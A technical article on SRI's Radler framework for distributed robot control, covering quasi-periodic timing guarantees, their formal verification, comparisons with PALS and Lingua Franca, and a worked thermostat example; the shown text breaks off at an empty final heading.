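# Natarajan Shankar's Radler Architecture for Verified Robots and Autonomous Vehicles

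## What Radler is and how its programs run

Radler is a software framework from the research institute SRI International for building robots, drones and other machines controlled by several programs working together. Each program runs periodically on its own clock. The designer specifies how often each program runs and how late its messages may arrive, and timing guarantees follow from these bounds. A build tool generates the code that connects the programs.

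Radler addresses a problem that nearly all robots and autonomous vehicles share. Their sensors, controllers and actuators (motors, brakes or heaters) run at different rates, often on different processors, and processor clocks drift. Bourke's *Quasi-synchrony* (2018) lists temperature, supply voltage and the ageing of the quartz crystal among the causes of this drift. A program that is correct by itself can therefore fail because its input is late, lost or out of date. The order of messages also matters. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car told to stop and then reverse. If the software handles the second command before the car has stopped, the car may try to reverse at high speed.

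### Origins

Natarajan Shankar, a computer scientist at SRI, developed Radler with several colleagues. His earlier work was on proofs that a computer can check, beginning with his 1986 doctoral thesis on Gödel's incompleteness theorem. He also helped develop SRI's Prototype Verification System (PVS), a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs.

*Assurance-Driven Design of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Shankar, July 2014) presented a notation called RADL, which then stood for Robot Architecture Definition Language. The US defence research agency DARPA, NASA and the National Science Foundation supported the work, and Shankar's group was applying it to a robot called the Landshark. *A Framework for High-Assurance Quasi-Synchronous Systems* (Larrieu and Shankar, October 2014) set out the underlying model of computation, the rules for when programs run and how they exchange data. Larrieu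 and Shankar checked their theorems about the model in PVS. *Design and verification of multi-rate distributed systems* (Li, Gérard and Shankar, 2015) described the language and the build tool.

SRI has since released the code under an open-source licence. The Ecosyste.ms software catalogue entry *Radler* dates the public repository to March 2017 and lists a change in March 2025. The fullest account of the framework is in *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022), a report by SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington for a DARPA programme on certifying software. In that report, RADL stands for Radler Architecture Definition Language, and the team applies the framework to a safety function for a drone.

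### One cycle of a node

A Radler system consists of nodes and topics. A node is a program that runs repeatedly on its own local clock. A topic is a named stream of messages with exactly one publishing node and any number of subscribers. For every topic to which it subscribes, a node has a mailbox, a buffer of fixed size that keeps the latest messages. Each cycle of a node then goes as follows:

1. The local clock and the operating system's scheduler start the node.
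2. The node reads its mailboxes, whatever they contain at that moment.
3. It applies its step function, the code that turns the mailbox contents into new messages. The step function can also use and update values that the node keeps from one cycle to the next.
4. It publishes the results, and the network carries them to the subscribers' mailboxes.
5. It waits for its next turn.

A node never waits for a message, and the arrival of a message does not start a node. Nodes that subscribe to each other's topics do not coordinate when they run. As a result, a node sometimes reads the same message twice because no new one has arrived, and sometimes misses one. A "lost" message in this model is normally one that reached the mailbox but was overwritten by a newer message before the subscriber read it.

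The model uses several timing bounds. Every node has a minimum and a maximum period, the shortest and longest time between the starts of two successive cycles. A node that stays within these bounds is called quasi-periodic. Every step function has a worst-case execution time, the longest it can take to finish. Every link from a publisher to a subscriber has a channel latency, the longest time from the start of the publisher's step to the message's arrival in the mailbox. Shankar and colleagues measure from the start of the step, so the latency includes the worst-case execution time.

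The example in Shankar's 2014 talk is a room thermostat. The thermometer node and the thermostat node each have a period of 49 to 51 milliseconds and a worst-case execution time of 2 milliseconds, and the message delay between them is bounded at 1 millisecond. That bound makes sense only if it covers transport alone. Under the 2022 definition, the same link would have a latency of 3 milliseconds.

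Even this narrow band of jitter produces the effects described above, without either node malfunctioning. Suppose the thermometer runs every 49 milliseconds and the thermostat every 51. In about two and a half seconds, the thermometer publishes 51 readings and the thermostat checks its mailbox 49 times. If the mailbox holds one message, the thermostat misses two readings. With the speeds reversed, it reads two of the messages twice.

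Delays add up in a similar way. In a slower version of the thermostat, Shankar and colleagues run the thermometer ten times a second and the thermostat twice a second, and allow at most 0.1 seconds for a message to arrive. If the room grows too cold just after a reading, the next reading comes 0.1 seconds later. The message then takes up to 0.1 seconds, and if it arrives just after the thermostat has read its mailbox, it waits another 0.5 seconds. The heater can therefore respond 0.7 seconds late, or slightly later because the periods themselves vary. The design is sound only if the room cannot cool past the permitted limit in that time.

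Radler helps the step function handle such inputs by setting two flags. It marks an input as stale if no new message has arrived since the previous cycle, which happens in normal operation. It sets a separate timeout flag if no message has arrived for longer than the publisher's period plus the channel latency. In that case, something has violated a timing assumption, and the publisher may have failed.

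Larrieu and Shankar called their model "quasi-synchronous", but the 2022 report calls it "quasi-periodic". The later term is safer because "quasi-synchronous" has a stricter meaning elsewhere. Paul Caspi, who had studied control systems as a consultant at Airbus, used it for systems in which no process runs more than twice between two successive runs of another. An ordinary Radler system can break that rule, for example with a thermometer that runs ten times a second and a thermostat that runs twice a second. *Soundness of the Quasi-Synchronous Abstraction*, by Baudart, Bourke and Pouzet, proves that the simplified model that uses Caspi's rule and replaces real time with discrete ticks is unsound in general for more than two processes. A property can hold in that model and fail in the real system. This result does not affect Radler's timing theorems, because their premises are the real-time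 bounds themselves.

### Logical and physical architecture

A Radler design has two layers. The logical architecture specifies the nodes, topics, periods and latencies, without regard to hardware. The physical architecture assigns the nodes to machines and operating systems, and the channels to networks. In the 2014 thermostat, for instance, the thermometer, controller and heater each have their own partition under a hypervisor, which is software that keeps virtual machines separate on one computer. The hypervisor also carries messages between the partitions.

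This division lets engineers check two parts of the reasoning about a system separately. They derive the timing guarantees from the logical architecture alone, and they show that the chosen processors and networks keep to the stated periods, execution times and latencies. If they move a node to another computer, they need to redo only the second part, as long as the old bounds still hold. Otherwise, they must enter the worse figures in the logical architecture and check whether the design still works.

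The third part is the code inside the nodes. A node interacts with the rest of the system only when it reads its mailboxes and when it publishes, so its step function is ordinary sequential code in between. An engineer can give the step function a contract stating what it may assume about its inputs and must ensure about its outputs, and check the code against it without simulating the other nodes. The thermostat's contract requires it to signal the heater to turn on when the reading falls below one threshold and off when it exceeds another. Shankar and colleagues derive the behaviour of the whole controller from the contracts and the timing guarantees together.

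### What Radler takes from ROS and what it adds

Radler runs on top of ROS, the Robot Operating System, widely used open-source software for connecting robot programs. Nodes, topics and the publish/subscribe pattern all come from ROS. According to the documentation in the *Radler* repository of SRI's Computer Science Laboratory (SRI-CSL), ROS sets up the nodes and channels, and Radler can generate code for both the original ROS and the newer ROS 2. The laboratory regards the move to ROS 2 as critical for security, partly because ROS 2 has no master node, the central process through which programs in the original ROS find one another.

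Radler's main addition to ROS is a set of commitments about time. Teper and colleagues explain that a ROS 2 timer can fire late because other code on the same node has not finished, and that ROS 2 offers no way to set a fixed offset between the timers of two components. A RADL description gives every node a period and a worst-case execution time, and every subscription a latency bound. It also specifies which machine each node runs on, which ROS leaves to the deployment. The timing figures are assumptions that the underlying platform has to satisfy, and generating code for ROS does not ensure that ROS meets them.

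Radler is also more restrictive than ROS. Any number of ROS nodes may publish on a topic, but a Radler topic has only one publisher, so a subscriber always knows where a message came from. Only the clock triggers a Radler node, whereas in ROS 2 an arriving message triggers the subscriber's code, which takes the oldest message in its queue. This difference probably accounts for much of the resistance to denial-of-service attacks that Li and colleagues attribute to RADL, because a flood of messages can overwrite a mailbox but cannot make the receiving node run more often or build up a backlog. A flood that saturates the network could still delay legitimate messages beyond their latency bound.

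### Why the clocks stay unsynchronised

Shankar rejected the alternative of synchronising the clocks, calling synchronous models "impractical for typical distributed control systems". Baudart and colleagues grant that synchronisation greatly simplifies reasoning, but they see a place for unsynchronised designs where the hardware is very simple, such as microprocessors on a serial link, and where subsystems must be fully independent, such as redundant networks that connect only at a voting unit.

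Radler's assumption is also easier to satisfy than clock synchronisation. It limits the time between a node's consecutive cycles, which a decent clock and scheduler can enforce without contacting other machines. Synchronisation limits the difference between two clocks' readings, which grows indefinitely unless the machines keep correcting it.

The drawback is that the order of events can differ from one run to the next. This is often harmless for continuous control, such as holding a temperature or a speed, because the feedback loop corrects small errors. Discrete logic is more fragile. Bourke considers two signals that swap values at the same instant, one going from false to true and the other from true to false, so that they are never both true. A third node that receives the first change slightly before the second will read both as true for one cycle, and may wrongly start an action if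 that combination triggers one. A state machine that misses a single overwritten message can end up in the wrong state permanently.

PALS (Physically Asynchronous, Logically Synchronous) eliminates such errors by making distributed nodes behave as if they shared one clock. In *PALS*, Sha, Al-Nayeem and colleagues give the example of two redundant flight-guidance computers, one active and one on standby. The pilot sends two commands to swap their roles. Because the computers' clocks are not synchronised, one computer receives the commands in two separate periods while the other receives both in one, and they then disagree about which is active.

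Under PALS every clock stays within a known error ε of true time, so that two clocks differ by at most 2ε. All the machines that take part in the joint computation use one period T. A machine reads its messages at the start of a period, computes, and holds back its output until at least H = 2ε − μ_min after the start, where μ_min is the shortest network transmission time. Without this pause, a message from a fast clock could reach a slow machine that was still in its previous period. The period must satisfy

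T > 2ε + max(α_max + q_max, H) + μ_max

where α_max is the longest time for a machine to complete its task, q_max the longest wait to get onto the network and μ_max the longest transmission time. Take an ε of 1 millisecond, 5 milliseconds for computing and queueing together, and transmission times between 0.5 and 3 milliseconds. T must then exceed 10 milliseconds, against 8 with perfect clocks. In return, every message arrives in the same numbered period in which its sender sent it, and Sha and colleagues prove that the machines pass through exactly the same states as they would under one perfect clock.

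Engineers can therefore verify the simple synchronous design and ignore the interleavings. In one case study of a standby system, an automatic check of all possible states took over 30 hours for the asynchronous version and less than 30 seconds for the PALS version. PALS sends no synchronisation messages itself, but it needs some other mechanism to keep the clocks synchronised. The common period must also be long enough for the slowest machine and link, though purely local control loops can run faster outside PALS.

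Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating concurrent programs, fixes the order of events but leaves their physical timing more open. Each event has a logical timestamp, and components handle events in timestamp order. The program text determines the order of events with the same timestamp. If one reading reaches a component by two routes with equal logical delays, the component always handles the two results in the same order, whichever arrives first. When a program runs on several machines, a component must get confirmation from a central coordinator that no earlier event can still arrive before it handles the next one.

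Teper and colleagues built a tool that applies this scheme to existing ROS 2 programs without changing their code. This is a practical advantage over Radler, whose users write step functions to fit its interface. They tested the tool on a 24-node benchmark modelled on self-driving software, in twenty one-minute runs on a desktop processor. The order of some pairs of operations varied between runs by up to 100% on their measure under ordinary ROS 2, but never varied under Lingua Franca. But programs must have only one publisher per topic, as in Radler, make no calls that block while waiting for a reply, and keep a fixed structure while running.

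The approaches differ most when a message is late. In PALS, the message may fall into the next period, which breaks the equivalence with a single clock. Lingua Franca lets the designer choose whether a component waits, which preserves consistency but delays its response, or goes ahead and runs special code if a message arrives after its logical time. A Radler node runs on schedule with the old value and a flag marking it as old. This suits a controller that must never stall, but the designer then has to show that the step functions behave acceptably under every sequence of repeated, skipped and delayed messages that the bounds allow.

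## The timing guarantees and how they are proved

Each guarantee concerns one publisher P and one subscriber S. It depends on each node's shortest and longest periods, written min(P), max(P), min(S) and max(S), and on the channel latency D. Larrieu and Shankar proved the basic theorems in PVS for arbitrary periods and latencies, so a designer only has to substitute the values for a particular system. Shankar and colleagues list the results in the 2022 report and give short arguments for several.

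In one example, a sensor has a period of 9 to 11 milliseconds, a controller 45 to 55, and an actuator 9 to 11. Each channel has a latency of 5 milliseconds.

| Guarantee | Formula | Sensor to controller | Controller to actuator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages stay in order | min(P) > D | 9 > 5 | 45 > 5 |
| S reads a message, or a newer one, within | D + max(S) | 60 ms | 16 ms |
| Age of a message when S uses it, at most | D + max(P) | 16 ms | 60 ms |
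| M, which limits arrivals between two reads | smallest M with M·min(P) > D + max(S) | 7 | 1 |
| Messages lost in a row, with a mailbox of size Q | M − Q, or none if Q ≥ M | 6 if Q = 1 | 0 if Q = 1 |
| k, the silent cycles that show P has failed | smallest k with k·min(S) > D + max(P) | 1 | 7 |

### Order, delay and age

Suppose P starts a step at time t. Its message reaches the mailbox by t + D, and P cannot start another step before t + min(P). If min(P) is greater than D, each message arrives before P starts its next step, so P's messages arrive in the order it sends them.

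With a latency of 12 milliseconds, the sensor would fail this test. A reading from time 0 could take the full 12 milliseconds while the next one, from time 9, takes only 1. The newer reading would arrive at 10, and the older one would overwrite it at 12. The condition is stricter than necessary on a network that always delivers messages in order, and Bourke assumes such a network. Larrieu and Shankar also give bounds for channels where overtaking can happen, but the results below assume that it cannot.

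In the worst case, a message sent at time t arrives at t + D, just after S has read its mailbox. S reads the mailbox again at most max(S) later, so by t + D + max(S) it has read either that message or a newer one that replaced it.

The age bound contains max(P) instead, because a working publisher keeps replacing its messages. If S uses a message sent at time t, the next message has not yet arrived. P sends the next message by t + max(P), and it arrives by t + max(P) + D, so S must read before then. The bound does not depend on the speed of S, because a slow subscriber skips more messages but still reads a recent one.

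These bounds add up along a chain. The controller works from a reading at most 16 milliseconds old, and the actuator uses a command at most 60 milliseconds after the controller began to compute it. The actuator's behaviour therefore depends on a reading at most 76 milliseconds old. The second channel's latency already includes the controller's computing time.

Reaction time also includes the wait for the next reading, which is at most 11 milliseconds. The controller runs within another 60 milliseconds and the actuator within 16 more, so the total is at most 87 milliseconds. Shortening the controller's period would speed up the response the most.

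The timing guarantees depend on every message reaching the mailbox within D. If the network drops a single sensor reading, the controller may have to use the previous one for another 11 milliseconds, which raises the age limit at the controller from 16 to 27 milliseconds.

### How many messages a mailbox can lose

Messages that arrive between two consecutive reads by S must have left P during that interval or up to D before it. That window is at most D + max(S) long, and P starts its steps at least min(P) apart, so P can send at most M messages in it. The mailbox keeps the last Q of them, so S misses at most M − Q in a row. The losses cannot continue unbroken into the next interval, because S has just read at least one message.

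The window for the sensor and controller is 60 milliseconds. Six sensor periods of 9 milliseconds take 54 milliseconds and seven take 63, so M is 7. A mailbox with one place can lose six readings in a row, while one with seven places loses none.

A one-place mailbox can actually lose six readings. If the controller reads its mailbox at 0 and 55 milliseconds, and readings arrive every 9 milliseconds from 0.5 to 54.5, then seven arrive between the reads and the last overwrites the other six. Even with a slow sensor and a fast controller, at least three new readings are guaranteed per cycle. A controller with a seven-place mailbox must therefore handle anything from three to seven new readings at once.

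Bourke derives a similar limit that also uses the shortest transmission delay. In the notation used here, with D_min for that delay, the largest number of messages overwritten in a row is

⌈(max(S) + D − D_min) / min(P)⌉ − 1

where the brackets mean rounding up. For the example this again gives six, whatever D_min is. The two limits can differ, however. If the controller's longest period were 53 milliseconds and every message took exactly 5, Bourke's formula would give five, and the Radler theorem would still give six. Radler's figure is safe but slightly pessimistic, because its model has no lower bound on latency.

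Shankar and colleagues conclude from the theorem that a publisher signaling a condition must include the signal in at least M − Q + 1 consecutive messages. In the example, a fault that the sensor reports in only one reading may go unnoticed, but seven consecutive reports are enough. The controller doesn't need to repeat its commands to the actuator, because the actuator runs so much faster that it reads every command, often several times.

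### Detecting a failed publisher

A subscriber can also use the bounds to detect that its publisher has stopped. While P works, the gap between consecutive arrivals is less than D + max(P), by the same reasoning as for age. If S completes k cycles without a new message, at least k·min(S) has passed. Once k·min(S) exceeds D + max(P), the publisher or the channel must have failed.

The actuator can conclude that the controller has failed if it receives no message from it for more than 60 milliseconds. Each actuator cycle lasts at least 9 milliseconds, so the actuator waits for seven silent cycles, which last at least 63 milliseconds, because six could last only 54. It counts its own cycles, so it doesn't need a timestamp in the message or a shared clock.

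Shankar and colleagues call the test conservative because it never flags a working publisher as failed as long as the bounds hold, though it takes some time to detect a real failure. The last command may take 16 milliseconds to reach the actuator's step function, and seven of the actuator's slowest cycles take 77 milliseconds. The actuator may therefore keep acting on that command until 93 milliseconds after the controller began its last completed step. The test also cannot distinguish a dead controller from a broken link or from a controller that is running later than its specification permits.

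### Searching for violations with a calendar

The PVS theorems cover how messages move between nodes, but not what a particular set of step functions will do with those messages. Li and colleagues added a method for checking real-time properties of a particular system. They encode the system with calendar automata and check it with SMT-based infinite-state bounded model checking.

Calendar automata come from earlier work on time-triggered protocols. *Modeling and Verification of a Fault-Tolerant Real-time Startup Protocol using Calendar Automata* (Dutertre and Sorea, 2004) introduced them to describe systems in continuous time without using continuously varying clocks. *Modeling and Verification of Time-Triggered Communication Protocols* (Sorea, Dutertre and Steiner, 2008) compares them to the calendar in discrete-event simulation, a list of future events that lets the program skip the empty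 time between them.

The calendar is a set of pairs, each with an event and the time at which it is due. For a quasi-periodic system, the events are node activations and message deliveries. Applied to the example, it works like this:

1. The sensor runs at time 0. The model adds the sensor's next activation, due at some time from 9 to 11, and the delivery of its reading, due by 5.
2. Time jumps to the earliest entry in the calendar. Nothing in the system changes during the jump except the current time.
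3. The event takes place. A delivery puts a message in a mailbox. An activation runs a step function and adds new entries.
4. The model removes the completed event and repeats from step 2.

The ordering condition requires D to be less than min(P), so each channel carries at most one message at a time and the calendar stays short. The example needs at most five entries, three for activations and two for deliveries.

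The times are real numbers, so even the sensor's first period can take infinitely many values, and a tool cannot try them one by one. An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver instead treats each time as an unknown with constraints such as 9 ≤ x ≤ 11. It determines whether any choice of values satisfies all the logical and arithmetic conditions.

Bounded model checking uses a solver to check whether the system can start in a permitted initial state, take a fixed number n of permitted steps and violate the property along the way. If it can, the solver's values form a concrete failing run, with the time of every event. If not, the engineer increases n. Rushby's *Infinite and Hybrid SAL* says this continues until a bug appears or the user runs out of resources or patience.

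A failing run proves that the model violates the property, but finding none proves only that no violation occurs within n steps, for every timing that the bounds allow. Those steps can cover a short period. In 50 milliseconds, the example produces about 17 events: five sensor activations, five actuator activations, one controller activation and six deliveries. If each event also needs a time jump, 100 steps cover roughly 150 milliseconds, so a check of that length would miss an error that takes a minute to build up.

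A technique called k-induction can extend the result to runs of any length. The solver first checks that the property holds for the first k steps. It then checks that after any k consecutive states that satisfy the property, reachable or not, the next state must also satisfy it. In *Real-Time System Verification by k-Induction*, Pike used this technique at NASA to verify a protocol that lets a node recover from a fault and rejoin the working nodes.

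The difficulty is that the solver may begin with a calendar that no real run could produce, such as one in which the controller's next activation is 500 milliseconds away, and report a failure. The engineer then has to find and prove an additional fact that excludes such states. To avoid this work, Saha, Misra and Roy proposed reducing calendar models to finite ones that ordinary model checkers can search completely. Li and colleagues describe their method as bounded model checking, which by itself rules out violations only up to the chosen depth.

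### Why Caspi's abstraction fails and Radler's proofs stand

Baudart and colleagues traced the unsoundness of Caspi's tick-based model to its assumption that every message takes exactly one tick. A node has therefore received another node's message if and only if it runs at a later tick than the sender.

Three nodes are enough to break this rule. Suppose A sends to B and C, and C sends to B. A runs at 0 milliseconds, C at 1 and B at 2. A's message takes 1 millisecond to reach B but 3 to reach C, and C's message takes 3 to reach B. C therefore runs without A's message, and B runs with A's message but not C's.

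A, B and C cannot be assigned consistent ticks. B must come later than A, because it has A's message. But B cannot come later than C, because it lacks C's message, and C cannot come later than A, because it lacks A's message. B therefore cannot come later than A, which is a contradiction. The tick model has no run that corresponds to this real one, so a model checker never examines it. Faster networks do not help, because the same pattern can occur with any delay above zero.

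Baudart and colleagues also give the exact conditions under which the abstraction is sound. They depend on the pattern of communication and on the delays:

- The triangle above is acceptable only if messages arrive instantly.
- If one node feeds two others and both of these feed a fourth, all transmission delays must be identical. A sensor that supplies two redundant controllers, which then report to a voter, has this pattern.
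- In a one-way ring, the shortest period must be at least the number of nodes times the longest delay. Five nodes with a 5-millisecond delay need periods of 25 milliseconds or more.
- In every case, two of the shortest periods plus the shortest delay must be at least as long as the longest period plus the longest delay.

A system without loops, such as three separate chains of filters leading to a voter, has to meet only the last condition.

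In their published paper, Baudart and colleagues cite both the 2014 and 2015 papers on Radler and call their own work "complementary" to the proofs about lost messages, message order and latency. The overview of their conference talk could suggest instead that the soundness result undermines the Radler papers, because it lists them among verification work on quasi-periodic systems, next to the quasi-synchronous abstraction.

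The mathematics supports that description. Like the PVS theorems, a calendar automaton uses real times instead of ticks and treats each delivery as a separate event. The counterexample to the tick model is an ordinary run of the calendar automaton, with deliveries at 1, 3 and 4 milliseconds. The result would affect Radler users only if they translated their designs into Caspi's model to check them with a discrete-time tool.

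### A model without time

Maryam Dabaghchian and Zvonimir Rakamarić of the University of Utah wanted to use such discrete tools without Caspi's restrictions. Their paper *A timeless model for the verification of quasi-periodic distributed systems* (2019) presents a model that removes time altogether. Their poster *Toward Liveness Verification of Quasi-Periodic Distributed Systems Using a Timeless Model* describes the model's construction in more detail. The construction starts from Larrieu and Shankar's account of nodes with different rates, expressed as a calendar.

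In a calendar, the current time increases forever, so the model never returns to an earlier state and the state space is infinite. Dabaghchian and Rakamarić delete the clock and the time jumps. The jumps never change the program's variables, so removing them leaves the sequence of program states the same apart from repetitions. An ordinary model checker such as SPIN can then search the model.

The model now uses the number of messages in the buffers to rule out impossible schedules. A node may publish only if the message would not push the number of lost messages above the maximum. A node may run only when its buffers hold at least the minimum number of messages that must have arrived since it last ran. With the figures above, the controller would have to wait for three new readings, and the sensor could not publish an eighth before the controller ran. Solving a separate constraint problem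 shows whether the model is sound for the given periods and delays.

When the model is sound, it includes every behaviour of the calendar model, so a safety property (something bad never happens) that holds in it also holds in the calendar model. The model also includes behaviours that cannot occur, and these cause false alarms. If it limits only the number of readings in each controller cycle, it allows seven in one cycle and seven in the next. That is impossible in the example, because fourteen readings need at least 117 milliseconds from first to last and the window for two cycles is at most 115. SPIN might report an error that depends on those fourteen readings, and an engineer would have to recognise that no real run can produce it.

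Liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens, are harder. Dabaghchian and Rakamarić use the example of a moving machine with a sensor and an actuator that run every 10 milliseconds, a controller that runs every 50, and an operator node that runs every 100. One desired property is that the machine's speed eventually becomes zero after the operator sends a stop command.

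The actuator runs more often than the controller, so it often has no new command when it runs. Its minimum number of required messages is therefore zero, and the model always permits it to run. Because the model has no clock, nothing forces the controller to take a turn, and the actuator can repeat its old command forever while the controller never acts on the order to stop. The liveness property therefore fails in the model, although a real controller would have run within 55 milliseconds.

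In slides with the same title as the 2019 paper, Dabaghchian and Rakamarić identify nodes with a minimum of zero as the source of this unfairness. On the poster, they suggest counting activations where necessary, leaving out nodes that have no effect on the environment, or doing both, and they describe this as work in progress. Counting activations would make the controller run eventually, but it would not restore deadlines, so checking whether the machine stops within 200 milliseconds would still require the PVS bounds or a calendar model.

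## From an architecture file to running code

The timing theorems assume periods and latencies chosen by an engineer. The engineer writes these figures in a RADL text file, which Radler's build tool combines with the engineer's C++ code to make executable programs. Shankar and colleagues illustrate this process with a room thermostat in their 2022 report.

### The thermostat in RADL

The system has five nodes and six topics:

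| Node | Subscribes to | Publishes |
|---|---|---|
| buttons | none | thermostat_button, thermostat_set |
| thermostat | thermostat_button, thermostat_set, thermometer_data | thermostat_data |
| heater | thermostat_data | heater_data |
| house | heater_data | house_data |
| thermometer | house_data | thermometer_data |

The house node represents the physical room. The thermometer node adds sensing noise to the temperature it receives and publishes the result as thermometer_data. The report's text names this topic heater_data, which is a mistake because the heater already publishes heater_data, a topic can have only one publisher, and the thermostat reads thermometer_data in the RADL file.

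Shortened, and with a named constant replaced by its value, the thermostat's declaration looks like this:

```
thermostat : node {
  SUBSCRIBES
    thermometer_temp { TOPIC thermometer_data MAXLATENCY 1msec }
  PUBLISHES
    heater_switch { TOPIC thermostat_data }
  CXX { CLASS "Thermostat" }
  PERIOD 50msec
}
```

Each entry under SUBSCRIBES gives a topic a local name and sets its channel latency, which is D in the theorems. CXX names the C++ class that contains the step function. Each topic has a separate declaration that lists the fields of its messages and their types. For example, a thermometer_data message holds one 32-bit number.

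The timing analysis needs a range for the period, to allow for jitter, and a worst-case execution time. The declaration gives a single period of 50 milliseconds and no worst-case execution time. Shankar's 2014 version gave both the range and the execution time, the latter in a field called WCET. The language still has that field, but the engineer has to prove that the step function finishes within the time it states.

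RADL describes the physical architecture in a value called the plant. The word refers here to the computers, though in control engineering it usually means the thing under control, which in this example is the room. The heater node runs alone on a Linux machine. A second computer runs LynxSecure, a separation kernel that divides the machine into isolated virtual machines. One of these runs the thermostat, and another runs the thermometer, buttons and house. Temperature readings therefore pass between virtual machines on one computer, while commands to the heater cross a network, so an engineer has to justify the latency of each link separately.

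### How delay turns into degrees

The thermostat has to keep the room's temperature between two limits, Low and High. It switches the heater on when the reading falls below Low + Δ and off when the reading exceeds High − Δ. The margin Δ has to be large enough to cover both the thermometer's error and the system's delay.

Let ε be the largest sensing error, ρ the fastest rate at which the room's temperature can change, and τ the longest total delay, including the wait for the next reading. Once the true temperature drops below Low + Δ − ε, every reading is below Low + Δ, even if the thermometer reads ε too high. The heater comes on at most τ later, and by then the room has cooled by at most ρτ more. It therefore stays at or above Low if

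ρτ ≤ Δ − ε

The same condition protects the upper limit. Shankar and colleagues print a different condition for it, (Low + Δ − ε)/ρ < τ, which sets a minimum for the delay instead of a maximum. It also contains Low, so the result depends on where the temperature scale has its zero.

The slower version of the thermostat described earlier can take up to 0.7 seconds to react. If we allow another 0.2 seconds for its command to reach the heater node and wait for that node's next cycle, τ is 0.9 seconds. If ε is 0.2 °C and ρ is 0.1 °C per second, Δ must be at least 0.29 °C. With a Low of 18 °C, the printed inequality would instead require a delay of more than three minutes.

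If the thermometer, thermostat and heater all ran every 50 milliseconds with 1-millisecond latencies, τ would be about 0.15 seconds and Δ could shrink to about 0.22 °C. The improvement is small because most of Δ comes from the sensor's error. Timing matters far more in a vehicle. At 20 metres per second, a car travels 18 metres in 0.9 seconds and 3 metres in 0.15 seconds.

The heater also must not switch too often, which requires a gap γ between the two switching thresholds. Because each reading can be wrong by ε in either direction, the room has to warm by at least γ − 2ε between switching on and switching off, which takes at least (γ − 2ε)/ρ seconds. For a minimum of 10 seconds, γ must be 1.4 °C, and High must be at least 1.98 °C above Low.

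### The step function

Radler creates one instance of the Thermostat class and calls its `step` function in every cycle. The function receives four structures: the input messages, their flags, the output messages to fill in, and the output flags. Variables in the class keep their values between calls.

The published step function first copies the target temperature and the on/off setting from the mailboxes. If the reading is above the target plus a tolerance, it turns the heater off. If the thermostat is on and the reading is below the target, it turns the heater on. In all other cases, it copies the thermostat's on/off setting to the heater.

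This last rule removes the gap between the thresholds. While the thermostat is on, the rule turns the heater on for any reading between the target and the target plus the tolerance, so the heater is on for every reading up to the upper threshold and off above it. When the room is near that temperature, sensor noise alone can reverse the command every 50 milliseconds. To preserve the gap, the function should repeat its previous command when the reading is between the thresholds.

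A check against the contract would not find this error, because the code satisfies the contract. The contract specifies what happens below one threshold and above the other, but not in between. A proof about the code can cover the requirement to avoid frequent switching only if the contract includes it.

### What the build tool generates

The build tool checks the types in the RADL file and writes a header file that defines the four structures for each node. It also generates the glue code, which starts the node, calls `step` at the specified period and moves messages between ROS and the mailboxes. The tool places these files in an ordinary ROS workspace, where a standard ROS command compiles them with the engineer's code. If the RADL file defines a plant, the tool also writes a ROS launch file to start the nodes.

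Step functions can use C++ libraries and, through a standard interface, Java code. Shankar and colleagues plan to use Java for work such as logging and database access, which is not critical to real-time response.

The glue code also handles the stale and timeout flags. An input carries a flag if the receiving node detected the condition itself or the publisher had already flagged the message. Before each call to `step`, the glue code combines the flags of all the inputs with a logical OR and sets the output flags to the result. `step` can then turn individual flags on or off.

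Suppose the thermometer fails while the room is cold. The thermostat's code never checks its flags, so it keeps sending heat commands based on the last reading. But each command now carries a timeout flag, and a heater node that checks for it can switch itself off. The flag doesn't indicate whether the heater node's own link or the thermometer has failed.

Stale flags spread in the same way during normal operation. A node that runs five times as often as its publisher receives no new message in about four of every five cycles, and by default marks its outputs in those cycles as stale. The engineer has to decide which old values are acceptable and clear their flags, or the flags will be of little use to downstream nodes.

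The tool can also add run-time checks on node periods and channel latencies. A node can check its period with its own clock, but latency is harder to measure because Radler's machines do not share a clock. The timeout rule depends only on the time since the last message. If a network delayed every reading by 30 milliseconds, readings would still arrive about 50 milliseconds apart and no timeout would occur, even though the RADL file limits latency to 1 millisecond. Detecting a constant delay requires synchronised timestamps or a round-trip measurement.

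### Floods of messages

According to *CryptoROS a Secure Communication Architecture*, any node in plain ROS can publish so many messages on a topic that the subscriber can do no useful work. Li and colleagues claimed that RADL is resilient against such denial-of-service attacks. Ruess and Shankar (2025) make a stronger claim in *Shift left / Shift up*, where they list "No DoS attacks" among the formally verified guarantees of the logical architecture.

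A flood of messages cannot make a Radler node run more often. But the timing theorems assume that a publisher never sends faster than its minimum period and that every message arrives within the latency bound, and an attacker may violate either assumption.

A flood can quickly break the latency bound. On a network link that carries 1 gigabit per second, 125 kilobytes of queued traffic take 1 millisecond to clear. About 83 full-size Ethernet packets ahead of a temperature reading would therefore delay it by the full latency bound. Linux and ROS also spend processor time on every packet they receive, which can delay the node's next cycle. If the attacker can publish on thermometer_data, false readings will overwrite the real ones even without a flood.

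The rule of one publisher per topic therefore needs enforcement at run time. SRI built Secure ROS, a modified version of the original ROS, for this purpose. Some of Radler's examples work with it. According to asundaresan's *Announcing Secure ROS*, a configuration file lists which publishers and subscribers may use each topic, and Secure ROS lets only those connect. It identifies them by IP address and relies on IPsec, a standard for protecting network traffic, to stop one machine from posing as another.

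Assigning nodes to machines is therefore a security decision. The thermometer, buttons and house nodes share an IP address, so Secure ROS would not stop a compromised buttons program from publishing false temperatures. The thermostat has its own address and virtual machine. IPsec does not prevent flooding either, because unwanted packets still use network bandwidth before the receiver rejects them.

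A RADL file can specify a separation kernel, LynxSecure or CertiKOS, as the platform for a machine. CertiKOS is a research kernel from Yale with machine-checked proofs. Either kernel can keep a faulty program in one virtual machine out of the memory of another on the same computer. If the kernel also reserves processor time for each virtual machine, a busy program cannot delay programs in the others. But the kernel has no control over traffic on the ordinary network that carries the thermostat's commands to the heater.

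Secure ROS is not available for ROS 2, and Ecosyste.ms' *Secure ROS* entry, last updated in March 2023, lists no code changes after February 2020. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) explain in *Robot Operating System 2* that ROS 2 has its own authentication, encryption and access-control policies, none of which the original ROS included. A RADL file already contains much of the information an access-control policy needs, since it lists every topic's publisher and subscribers.

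### How far the proofs reach

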